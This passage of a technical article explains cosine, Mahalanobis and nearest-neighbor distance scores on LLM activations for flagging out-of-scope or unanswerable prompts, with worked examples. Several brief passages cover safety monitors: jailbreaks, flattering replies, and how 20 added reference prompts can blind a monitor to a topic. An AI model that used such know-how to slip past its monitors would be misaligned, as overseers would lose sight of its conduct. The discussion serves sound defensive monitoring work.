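# Distance scores on large language model activations for flagging unfamiliar and unanswerable prompts

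## What a distance score can flag

A large language model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, before it starts writing its reply. Each list marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A distance score measures how far the point for a new prompt lies from the points for a reference set, which is a set of prompts that the system's builder chose beforehand. When the distance is large, the system can decline to answer, ask the user a question or hand the prompt to a person. The method doesn't need examples of bad prompts to learn from, and it doesn't change the model.

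Suppose a veterinary practice runs an assistant for questions about medicines for dogs and cats, with a few thousand such questions as its reference set. One owner asks whether she can give her dog's prednisone, a steroid, with food. Another asks for the capital of Australia. A third writes, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" This last question comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models decline to answer when they should. The dose depends on the dog's weight (60 mg for a 12 kg dog), which the owner hasn't given, so a model that names a dose anyway has made it up.

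The question about Australia is easy to answer but unfamiliar, meaning unlike the prompts in the reference set. The technical term is out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that it comes from a different source than the reference prompts. The dose question is familiar in subject and wording but unanswerable, because it doesn't state a weight, which a correct answer needs. A distance score is directly relevant to familiarity, but a builder would have to test whether it also helps identify unanswerable prompts. The dose question gives some reason to doubt that it does, since the reference set probably contains many questions that differ from it only by stating a weight.

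### From prompt to vector

Most current chatbots run on a decoder-only transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward component then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received, and the sum is the token's hidden state at that layer (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Embeddings*). In Qwen-3 8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, each hidden state has 4,096 entries.

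Each token in a decoder attends only to the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state draws on the entire text. This makes it a common choice for representing a prompt, according to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026). Computing it takes one pass over the prompt, before the model generates anything.

Training partly explains why similar prompts end up near each other. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a larger product means a more likely token. Two prompts that call for the same continuations need similar products, and similar hidden states produce them. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) proves an idealized version of this. If a network is flexible enough and trains for long enough, the hidden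 states of contexts that share the same set of possible next tokens converge on the same direction, even when those tokens follow them with different frequencies. The paper's main test used a four-layer transformer, simplified children's stories and a vocabulary of 104 tokens. This setup is much simpler than a working chatbot, so the result explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular pair of prompts. A follow-up, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), traces broader concepts to the same pattern of which words follow which contexts.

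The same mechanism can bring unlike texts together. Zhang and colleagues give two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both break off where the next word is almost certainly "done" or "complete". Their final hidden states may lie close together although the sentences have little in common. Earlier layers seem to reflect meaning better. *TokDrift* (2025) compared last-token hidden states in a Qwen model before and after rewriting code to change its tokens but not its function. Similarity was usually high in the middle layers and dropped again at the output.

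### Score, threshold, abstention

A distance score reduces the activation vector for a prompt x to a single number, d(x), which is higher for prompts farther from the reference set. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) reject x if d(x) ≥ θ and accept it otherwise. The builder chooses the threshold θ.

A rejection usually leads to some form of abstention. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as refusing to answer a query, in full or in part. Kirichenko and colleagues also count replies that express uncertainty or point out what the prompt lacks. This difference matters in the veterinary case, because the useful response to the dose question is to ask for the dog's weight.

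Wen and colleagues name three considerations that should lead a system to abstain: the query has no answer, the model's confidence in its response is too low, or the exchange conflicts with human values. Distance from a reference set is not one of them, so a builder who ties abstention to distance adds a fourth, that the prompt falls outside what the system was meant for. This can be a good reason to decline, but it needs its own justification, because the model may well be able to answer an out-of-scope question correctly, such as what the capital of Australia is.

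A prompt's distance score also does not depend on the model's reply. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish scores on a query alone from scores on a query together with its answer. A distance computed from the prompt is the first kind, so it is the same whether the model answers correctly or makes a mistake. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores, including distance methods, on four benchmarks. They found that the link with hallucination (statements that the supplied text or the model's expected knowledge fails to support) varied widely and was often weak.

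### Far and near

Some unfamiliar prompts are harder to catch than others. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two reference sets. The first contains sentences for sentiment analysis, such as "Nelson's intentions are good." Relative to this set, "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD because it comes from another domain and another task. The second contains requests to a bank about transfers, such as "I would like to make a transfer." Relative to this set, "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD because it is also about banking but belongs to a category, balances, that the set leaves out.

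Both labels depend on the reference set. If the bank added balance questions to its collection, the second prompt would become familiar even though its wording and the model stayed the same. Liu and colleagues found that near-OOD prompts were clearly harder for LLaMA models than far-OOD ones, which is expected if vectors reflect a prompt's subject and likely continuation.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to inferring unfamiliarity from distance. Such methods test whether an input's features lie far from those seen before, not whether the input comes from a different source. The researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' vectors overlapped heavily with the cats' because nothing in the training had required features that tell the two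 apart, and a distance score did barely better than guessing.

A language model trained on a vast range of text is less likely to lack the needed features altogether. The objection still partly applies, because only a few directions in the activation space may separate familiar from unfamiliar prompts, and those directions depend on the unfamiliar prompts. A builder who has only the reference set has to guess which directions matter.

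### Three grounds of unanswerability

A question can lack an answer for different reasons. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, sort them by where the gap lies, and for each they use two existing datasets:

- The question omits the information, as in a math problem without one of its quantities. The prednisone question belongs here.
- The supplied text omits it. A user provides a passage and asks something that the passage does not settle.
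- No one knows the answer. Their example is "Did we invent math or discover it?"

Under this definition, a question is answerable if someone could answer it from what is given and what people know, even if a particular model gets it wrong. AbstentionBench has a broader scheme, with separate categories for false premises, subjective questions and outdated answers. It also classifies a math problem with its opening facts removed as lacking context, whereas Kamiński and colleagues treat missing quantities as a problem with the question itself. Comparing results across the two therefore requires checking which questions fall under each label.

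How researchers build such datasets affects what a distance score could detect. Some datasets for missing information consist of near-identical pairs of prompts. In one, every question appears twice, once with the paragraph needed to answer it and once with a similar paragraph that lacks the answer. The two prompts in a pair should be about equally familiar to the model. Classifiers trained on labelled examples can still use the hidden states to tell many of them apart, so the hidden states carry some information about whether the answer is missing. But a distance score has no labels to separate that information from differences in topic and phrasing.

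In the standard test sets, questions that no one can answer come from a different source than the answerable ones. Kamiński and colleagues found that a classifier using word frequencies alone separates the two groups well, so a distance score might do well on these sets by reacting to style. Conversely, in ROSTD, a dialogue dataset that Podolskiy and colleagues used to test for unfamiliarity, the out-of-distribution part consists mainly of subjective, under-specified or over-emotional utterances. A high result there doesn't show which of these qualities the detector responded to.

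### Two measures, ten prompts

Two measures are common in tests of these scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FAR@95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, is the share of unfamiliar prompts that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Invented scores for ten prompts to the veterinary assistant show how both measures work.

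| Prompt | Score | Familiar? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I give my dog's prednisone with food? | 2.1 | yes | yes |
| My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her? | 2.4 | yes | no |
| How do I get a tablet into my cat? | 2.9 | yes | yes |
| How long does this drug act, going by the leaflet below? (The leaflet gives no figure.) | 3.3 | yes | no |
| What if I miss one of my dog's thyroid tablets? | 3.8 | yes | yes |
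| How do I clip a rabbit's claws? | 4.6 | no | yes |
| Will my dog still be on heart tablets in three years? | 5.2 | yes | no |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 7.0 | no | yes |
| Who will win the 2050 World Cup? | 8.3 | no | no |
| How do you say "good morning" in Welsh? | 9.1 | no | yes |

With the unfamiliar prompts as the positive cases, the four unfamiliar and six familiar prompts make 24 pairs. The unfamiliar prompt has the higher score in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. The exception is the prompt about the rabbit's claws (4.6), which scores below the familiar one about the heart tablets (5.2). With the same scores but the unanswerable prompts as the positive cases, there are again 24 pairs, and the unanswerable prompt has the higher score in only 12. That gives an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

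FAR@95 is measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar prompts. With only six of them, that means accepting all six, so the threshold must be just above 5.2. The rabbit question then passes too, which makes one of the four unfamiliar prompts accepted and FAR@95 25%. The name "false alarm rate" is awkward, because the measure counts unfamiliar prompts that raise no alarm. Some researchers instead report how many familiar prompts a system rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Podolskiy and colleagues give both versions, and the two can differ widely. One older detector in their comparison had an error rate of 31% on one version and 51% on the other.

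A distance score can have a good AUROC but a poor FAR@95. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to distinguish pictures of house numbers from pictures of the everyday objects they had trained their image classifier on. The plain form of their score reached an AUROC of 0.94, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 45% of the house numbers.

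### Early history

The score in that experiment was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. Lee and colleagues computed it to the nearest class of training images and, with refinements, beat the best earlier detector in every out-of-distribution test they ran. In 2021 Podolskiy and colleagues applied the method to text encoders, smaller models that represent text without generating it. After fine-tuning an encoder to recognize users' requests, they reached an AUROC of 0.98 on CLINC150, the dataset from which Liu and colleagues later took their banking prompts. Work on large decoders began in 2022 with Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which used a variant of the score on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Its reference set held ordinary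 requests for help. With no harmful examples to learn from, the best layers separated harmful prompts from these requests with an AUROC of about 0.85, which rose to 0.94 with ten harmful examples. Later that year Ren, Luo and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied distance scores to summarization and translation systems, which pair an encoder with a decoder, and used them to withhold outputs likely to be poor. Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA decoders of 7 to 65 billion parameters in 2023. More recently, *Trust The Typical* (2026) used safe prompts as the reference set and treated toxic, adversarial and off-topic prompts as departures from it.

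## Collecting reference prompts and reading out their vectors

The choice of reference set determines what counts as familiar. Builders can rarely get the model's training data, which might seem the natural choice. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, note that the pretraining data of general-purpose models is huge and usually not public, and that a model may do badly on parts of it anyway. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) adds that even when the data is available, nobody knows which features of the data a model uses. Large models are also trained in several phases on different material, and Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) write in *AP-OOD* that this makes it ambiguous what "in-distribution" means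 for them.

Most systems should use a sample of intended traffic as their reference set, not pretraining data. The veterinary practice, for example, wants to flag the question about Australia even though the model's training text surely covers it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a gate that decides whether a request falls within an agent's scope or should go elsewhere, and fits the detector to in-scope requests only. The best source of reference prompts is a log of real questions. Before launch, staff have to write the questions themselves, and theirs will probably be tidier than what pet owners type.

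The same prompt can be near one reference set and far from another. Liu and colleagues used a set of sentiment sentences as the reference set in one test and as the unfamiliar prompts in another, where the reference set was newsgroup posts. LLaMA-7B's hidden states gave an AUROC above 0.99 in both tests. The sentence "Nelson's intentions are good" should therefore score low against the sentiment set and high against the newsgroup posts.

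Adding a few prompts to the reference set can greatly change what gets flagged. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a monitor from a safety classifier and the Mahalanobis distance to a set of safe conversations, virtually none of them in Swahili. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that had been machine-translated into Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, that share fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many unsafe conversations as before. This is probably because the additions increased the set's variance in a direction where it had almost none, which shrinks Mahalanobis distances in that direction. False alarms are therefore easy to fix, but 20 stray prompts might also stop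 the monitor from flagging a whole topic that the builder wants flagged.

### From prompt to stored vector

To read out a vector, the builder puts the prompt in the production chat template, runs the model on it once, stopping before the first output token, and saves a hidden state from a fixed layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which looks for signs of malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes, takes its hidden states at the same stage, from a token position that depends on the model's chat template.

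A chat template wraps the user's text in markers that show who is speaking, often with standing instructions in front. The last token of the prompt is then usually part of a marker, and its hidden state reflects the wrapping as well as the question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) located the direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, then put unrelated template text in front of the same statements and located it again. In most layers, the new direction had a low cosine similarity to the old one. This result concerns trained classifiers, not distance scores, but a distance score's mean and covariance matrix describe the same space, so a builder who changes the template or the standing instructions should recompute both.

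A middle layer is a sensible place to start. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every embedding task tested, by 2% to 16% on average, and in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* the middle layers of the large models gave the best distance scores. The evidence is less consistent on whether to use the last token or an average over tokens. When Feng and colleagues computed distances inside their fine-tuned safety classifier, they caught 44.8% of unsafe conversations with the last token and 39.3% with an average, but the two performed equally well inside the same model before fine-tuning. Shaheen and Mendelson, who first convert hidden states into sparser features, found averages more stable. An average has to leave out padding, the filler tokens added to make all prompts in a batch the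 same length.

Averaging token vectors can also erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In a toy case from Hofmann and colleagues, each text has two tokens and each token's vector has two entries. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are about (0, 0), so no score computed from them can tell the texts apart, even though no unfamiliar token lies near a familiar one. Hofmann and colleagues therefore learn which tokens to weight more heavily. On a summarization model with BBC articles as its reference set, their method recognized articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for Mahalanobis distance on plain averages.

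Numerical precision belongs on the list of things to hold fixed. Operators often store a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, which rounds them. Liu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B at three precisions, with the sentiment sentences as the reference set:

| Precision | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| 16-bit | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| 8-bit | 0.955 | 0.960 |

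Running the model at 16 bits barely reduced the Mahalanobis score's accuracy. At 8 bits, the score put about 45 in every 1,000 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar prompts in the wrong order, compared with 9 at full precision. The test compared whole models at different precisions. It didn't cover fitting the score on a 16-bit copy and then deploying an 8-bit one, which is the mistake a builder is more likely to make. Rounding to 8 bits would then shift the new vectors but not the reference vectors, and part of every distance would come from the rounding.

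### Scoring the prompt or the answer

A builder can also measure how far the hidden states of the model's reply lie from those of reference replies. The system must then generate a full reply before it can abstain, but this can reveal failures that can't be detected from the prompt. Ren and colleagues describe a summarizer, trained on BBC articles, that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

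Ren and colleagues compared scoring the input with scoring the output by fitting one distribution to the articles and another to human-written summaries. For telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.65 on the article and 0.94 on the generated summary. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same type of summarizer and got 0.69 and 0.63, so it's unclear whether scoring the output is better. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues appear to have fitted the score to model-generated summaries instead of human-written ones. In Ren and colleagues' translation tests, a variant of the score that also subtracts the distance to general web text did about equally well on inputs and outputs.

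For question answering with decoder models, how well distance scores work depends heavily on how the answer is read out. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested whether distance could pick out bad answers from Llama and Gemma models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Averaging an answer's token vectors and scoring the average usually worked no better than rejecting answers at random. Scoring each token separately and averaging the scores worked better on nearly every dataset. Building the reference set only from answers that had passed a correctness check helped further. The distance then measures how much a reply differs from known good answers, but the method now needs labels because someone has to grade answers first.

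Feng and colleagues separate the two kinds of oddity in their test data. Some of their sets contain unusual prompts, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Others pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies, such as extreme flattery, which a score on the prompt alone can't detect. Scoring the answer can also miss problems. If the veterinary assistant replies "60 mg" to the owner who never gave her dog's weight, the reply resembles many correct ones, so its distance from them may well be small.

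### Faults to look for before fitting

Duplicates are the easiest fault to find. Copies of one popular question pull the mean toward that question's vector, and a copy in both the fitting data and the test data makes the detector look better than it is. The builder can find exact copies by comparing the texts after lowercasing them and removing punctuation. To find near-copies, the builder can list the closest pairs of reference vectors and read the prompts at the top of the list.

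Finding off-topic prompts takes two checks. The first is to score each reference prompt against a fit to all the others, then read the highest-scoring ones. This finds isolated off-topic prompts but can miss a cluster of them, because its members make one another familiar, as happened with the 20 Swahili conversations. The second check is to have a language model judge a random sample against a written description of the scope. Feng and colleagues used a similar audit to check that the failures in their test sets were absent from their training set. For most failures, the judge reported a match in less than 3% of training conversations, and for one failure it reported a match in 7.8%. They attribute these matches mainly to the judge's errors, so a person should read the flagged items before deleting any.

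Reference prompts can also be on topic and still differ from real traffic:

- In length. Staff may write one-line questions while owners paste in whole discharge letters. Plotting token counts for both groups shows the gap, and plotting scores against length for familiar prompts shows whether the detector reacts to it.
- In language. A language identifier run over both groups gives the shares. Translating some reference prompts and scoring the translations then shows how much language alone adds to the distance, which is in effect what the Swahili test did.
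- In template. The builder can send a few reference prompts through the live system and compare the token sequences and vectors with the stored ones. They should agree up to small rounding differences. If they don't, the cause may also be a different layer, precision or treatment of padding.

Test prompts are also worth checking, because a set from another domain may share much of the reference set's vocabulary. None of the scores that Ren and colleagues tried on their translation model flagged legal texts as unfamiliar. They found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal set also occurred in the reference data, the highest share of any test set from outside that data.

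### Fitting, calibration and test parts

Once the set is clean, the builder divides it into three parts. The builder uses the fitting part to obtain the mean, the covariance matrix or the stored neighbors, the calibration part to set the threshold, and the test part to measure how the finished detector performs.

Fitting and calibration need separate prompts because a fitted mean and covariance matrix match the prompts they were estimated from better than new ones. Suppose both are estimated from 10,000 vectors of 4,096 entries. The squared Mahalanobis distances of the fitting prompts then average 4,096, whatever their distribution. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, new prompts from the same source average about 6,900. A threshold set on the fitting prompts would therefore reject nearly every new question, including familiar ones.

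The test part guards against a subtler error, which is judging the detector on the same prompts used to tune it. Feng and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations outside the training data, so only further familiar conversations could show whether that rate holds. Choosing the layer or pooling on the test prompts causes the same problem. A builder who tries 30 layers on those prompts and reports the best has partly fitted the detector to them. If no unfamiliar prompts are available for this choice, one category of the reference set can stand in for them. Liu and colleagues built their banking test this way, using half of the request categories as the reference set and the other half as unfamiliar prompts. The veterinary practice could leave out its thyroid questions, pick the layer that best separates them from the rest, and put them back before the final fit.

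Vazhentsev and colleagues fit their means and covariance matrices on half of the training data, use the other half to learn how to combine the layers' scores, and then refit on all of the data. The refit changes the distances too. Because it includes more prompts, new prompts of a familiar kind tend to score lower, so a threshold chosen before the refit must be set again on prompts left out of it.

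A random split is adequate if the prompts are independent, but logged prompts seldom are. One owner may ask the same thing three times in a conversation, and questions about ticks arrive in spring. Keeping each conversation within one part of the split prevents near-copies from ending up in different parts. Taking the test part from the most recent weeks gives a better estimate of how the detector will perform on next month's questions.

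## Computing cosine, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores

The fitting part of the reference set is now a list of n vectors, r₁ to rₙ, each with D entries. A score compares the vector h of a new prompt with this list or with a summary of it. The resource estimates below assume 10,000 reference prompts, 4,096 entries per vector and four bytes per number. Some papers flip the sign of the score. Lee and colleagues, for example, negate the distance to get a confidence score, so anyone copying a formula should check whether a higher score means a larger or smaller distance.

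### Cosine distance

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors:

d(h, m) = 1 − (h · m) / (‖h‖ ‖m‖)

Here h · m is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The version that needs the least computation uses the mean μ of the reference vectors as m. The builder computes μ once and stores it in 16 KB. Each query then needs about 4,096 multiplications, plus about as many to compute the query vector's length. Unusually long reference vectors pull the mean toward their own direction, but scaling every reference vector to length 1 before averaging prevents this.

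The other version compares the query with every reference vector and keeps the smallest distance. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) used it on text classifiers in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*. It requires storing all the vectors, which take up 164 MB, and doing about 41 million multiplications per query. A model with eight billion parameters does roughly eight billion multiplications for each token it reads, so the search adds about 0.5% of the multiplications needed to read one token.

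Ignoring length loses little information if all vectors are about equally long. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which presents a method for recognizing machine-written text, relies on this. It reports that lengths vary little in GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after pooling the last fifth of a text's tokens over the last eight layers. Within each class, human or machine, the vectors also clustered around a single average direction, which makes the mean a suitable reference for comparison. The last token's vector from a middle layer may not share these properties, so it's worth plotting the lengths before discarding them.

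Cosine distance works poorly when all vectors share a large common component, because every angle is then small. Liu and colleagues describe this problem in the older BERT family of encoders, whose vectors lie in a narrow cone. They attribute cosine distance's good results on LLaMA to its more evenly spread vectors. A builder who finds such a cone can subtract the reference mean from all vectors before computing cosine distance. The new mean is then zero and has no direction, so vectors can be compared with the closest reference vector but not with the mean.

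### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much the reference vectors vary in each direction. With Σ as their covariance matrix, its square is

d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The formula is easier to understand as a change of coordinates followed by an ordinary distance:

1. Compute μ and Σ from the fitting vectors. Then find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are D perpendicular directions along which the reference vectors are uncorrelated. Each has an eigenvalue λⱼ, the variance of the reference vectors along it.
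2. Subtract μ from the query vector and measure how far the result extends along each direction. Call these lengths lⱼ.
3. Divide each lⱼ by the standard deviation √λⱼ.
4. Square the results and add them up. The sum of lⱼ²/λⱼ is d², and its square root is the distance.

Statisticians call the division in step 3 whitening. Afterwards the reference vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from their center. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking. Lee and colleagues on images and *Trust The Typical* on safe and toxic texts both got better separation with the Mahalanobis distance than with the Euclidean distance on unwhitened vectors.

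The builder stores μ and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which together take 67 MB, and each query takes about 17 million multiplications. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) reports 40 seconds for fitting and 3 milliseconds per query on translation models. Getting a usable inverse of Σ from a limited number of prompts is harder than any of these steps.

The distance has a direct link to probability. If the reference vectors follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the density p at h satisfies

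−log p(h) = ½ d²(h) + ½ log |Σ| + (D/2) log 2π

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The last two terms are the same for every query, so ranking prompts by distance is the same as ranking them from most to least probable under the fitted Gaussian. Real vectors fit this assumption loosely. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the vectors of an image classifier, and the vectors of each class failed it. The distance is still well defined in such cases, but a large value no longer corresponds to a known probability.

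Vector length can also distort the score. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that scores in several image classifiers rose with vector length, whether or not the images were familiar. Single-color images often escaped detection because they produce short vectors. Scaling all vectors to length 1 before computing μ and Σ improved detection consistently across 44 classifiers. A language model whose vectors already have similar lengths has less to gain from this step.

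### Three queries in two dimensions

Suppose that each vector had only two entries, and that the reference vectors had mean (3, 1), variances 4 and 0.25, and no covariance. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5, so the reference prompts form a flat, wide cloud. Three queries get the following distances from the mean:

| Query | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.012 |
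| (3, 2.5) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.069 |
| (6, 2) | 3.16 | 2.5 | 0 |

The query (6, 1) lies 3 units from the mean in the direction where reference prompts vary most, which is 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations. The query (3, 2.5) lies 1.5 units from the mean, but in the direction where they vary least, so it is 1.5/0.5 = 3 standard deviations away. Euclidean distance therefore ranks these two queries in the wrong order if the aim is to find prompts unlike the reference set.

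Cosine distance ranks the two vectors in the same order as Mahalanobis distance because (3, 2.5) makes a larger angle with the mean (3, 1) than (6, 1) does. If the two variances were swapped, the cosine distances from the mean would stay the same, but the Mahalanobis distances would become 6 for (6, 1) and 0.75 for (3, 2.5). Cosine distance to a mean ignores spread, so it gives the right order here partly by luck.

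The third query, (6, 2), is exactly twice the mean, so it points in the same direction and its cosine distance is 0, the lowest possible value. Its Mahalanobis distance is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so it is more unusual than (6, 1) by this measure. Cosine distance ignores the vector's length, which removes irrelevant variation if length reflects the prompt's format but hides unfamiliar prompts if length reflects the subject.

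### When the reference set has several clusters

A single mean and covariance matrix describe one cloud of points. If the reference prompts form several clouds, the mean can fall in the empty space between them. Suppose the veterinary practice's questions about tablets lie around −5 on some axis and its questions about insulin injections around 5, with equally many of each and a variance of 1 within each group. Together they have mean 0 and variance 26. A query at 0 resembles neither group but gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, so it ranks as more familiar than a typical insulin question at 5, which gets 5/√26, or about 0.98.

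Darrin and colleagues found this pattern in translation models. When they projected the encoder's hidden states onto two dimensions, they saw several separate clusters instead of one cloud. They conclude that the usual Mahalanobis score rests on an assumption that is false for text generation. The score can still be useful, and it was the best of the existing detectors they tried on dialogue data. The false assumption is a problem only for unfamiliar prompts that lie between the clusters, not for those outside all of them.

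Class means are the standard repair. The builder labels each reference prompt with one of C classes, computes a mean μ_c for each, subtracts from every vector the mean of its own class, and computes one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. The score is the smallest distance to any class:

d²(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

In the example, Σ is now 1, the query at 0 has a distance of 5, and the typical insulin question has a distance of 0. If the builder whitens the query once and then compares it with the whitened class means, each extra class adds only 16 KB and about 4,096 multiplications.

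Using one covariance matrix for all classes helps when some classes have too few prompts to estimate their own. It also keeps the score consistent with the Gaussian density. With separate matrices, the term ½ log |Σ| would differ between classes, and the builder would have to add it back before comparing them. But a shared matrix assumes that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein found that this assumption was far from true in the image classifiers where the Mahalanobis score did badly. Scaling the vectors to length 1 roughly halved the mismatch in one of those classifiers and cut it by more than a third in another.

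Labels are harder to get in text generation than in classification because, as Darrin and colleagues point out, a generator has no natural classes apart from the tens of thousands of tokens it can output. The builder of a narrow system can instead group prompts by topic, such as dosing, side effects and missed doses, or with a clustering algorithm. New topics are easy to add later. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance matrix and average that matrix into the shared one, giving each class equal weight. If the new topic has far fewer prompts than the old ones, weighting by the number of prompts stays closer to the original definition of the shared matrix.

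### Nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor score needs neither labels nor a Gaussian. Sun and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Scale every reference vector to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the query vector to length 1 as well.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the query to each stored vector and sort the distances.
4. Take the k-th smallest as the score.

A small k-th distance means that k reference prompts lie close to the query, so the reference set is dense there, whatever shape the clusters have. A query in the gap between tablet and insulin questions has no close neighbors and gets a high score. In the researchers' tests, averaging the distances to the k closest vectors worked about as well as using the k-th distance.

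The scaling in step 1 is essential. Without it, FAR@95 rose from 38% to about 99% in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so the distances between familiar images were large too. After scaling, the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors is twice their cosine distance, so a nearest-neighbor score with k = 1 ranks prompts in the same order as the cosine distance to the closest reference vector.

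The choice of k depends on the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 and k = 200 for two sets of 50,000 images and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, or between about 0.1% and 0.4% of the reference vectors. For 3,000 veterinary questions, those proportions would suggest a k between 3 and 12, although the right range for language models could be different. A larger k also reduces the effect of off-topic prompts in the reference set. With k = 1, a single off-topic prompt makes everything near it look familiar, whereas with k = 12 it takes a dozen. Prompts added on purpose must also number at least k to have this effect. Feng and colleagues fixed their false alarms with twenty Swahili prompts, which would not be enough in a nearest-neighbor score with k = 50.

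The nearest-neighbor score needs the same storage and computation as cosine distance to the closest vector, so with 10,000 reference prompts it takes more than twice as much computation per query as Mahalanobis distance. Below about 4,096 prompts it takes less, because the list of vectors is smaller than the covariance matrix. On ImageNet, the classifier alone took 7 milliseconds per image, and searching all the stored vectors added about 3. A random 1% of the vectors, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, did about as well as the full set.

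Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbor score gives every direction equal weight, so a few high-variance directions unrelated to the subject can determine which neighbors count as close. Whitening the vectors before the search would correct this, but it requires estimating Σ, which the nearest-neighbor score otherwise avoids.

### Subtracting a background distance

Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from thousands of directions, most of which may not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar prompts. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) simulates this situation in 1,024 dimensions. On the first axis, familiar points lie around −1 and 1 and unfamiliar ones around −3 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.25. On the other 1,023 axes, all points follow the same distribution.

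The first axis separates the groups completely. It adds about (2/0.25)² = 64 to an unfamiliar point's squared distance from the nearest class. But the remaining axes add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. This random variation partly hides the difference of 64, so the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.83.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second squared distance:

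d²_rel(h) = d²(h) − d₀²(h)

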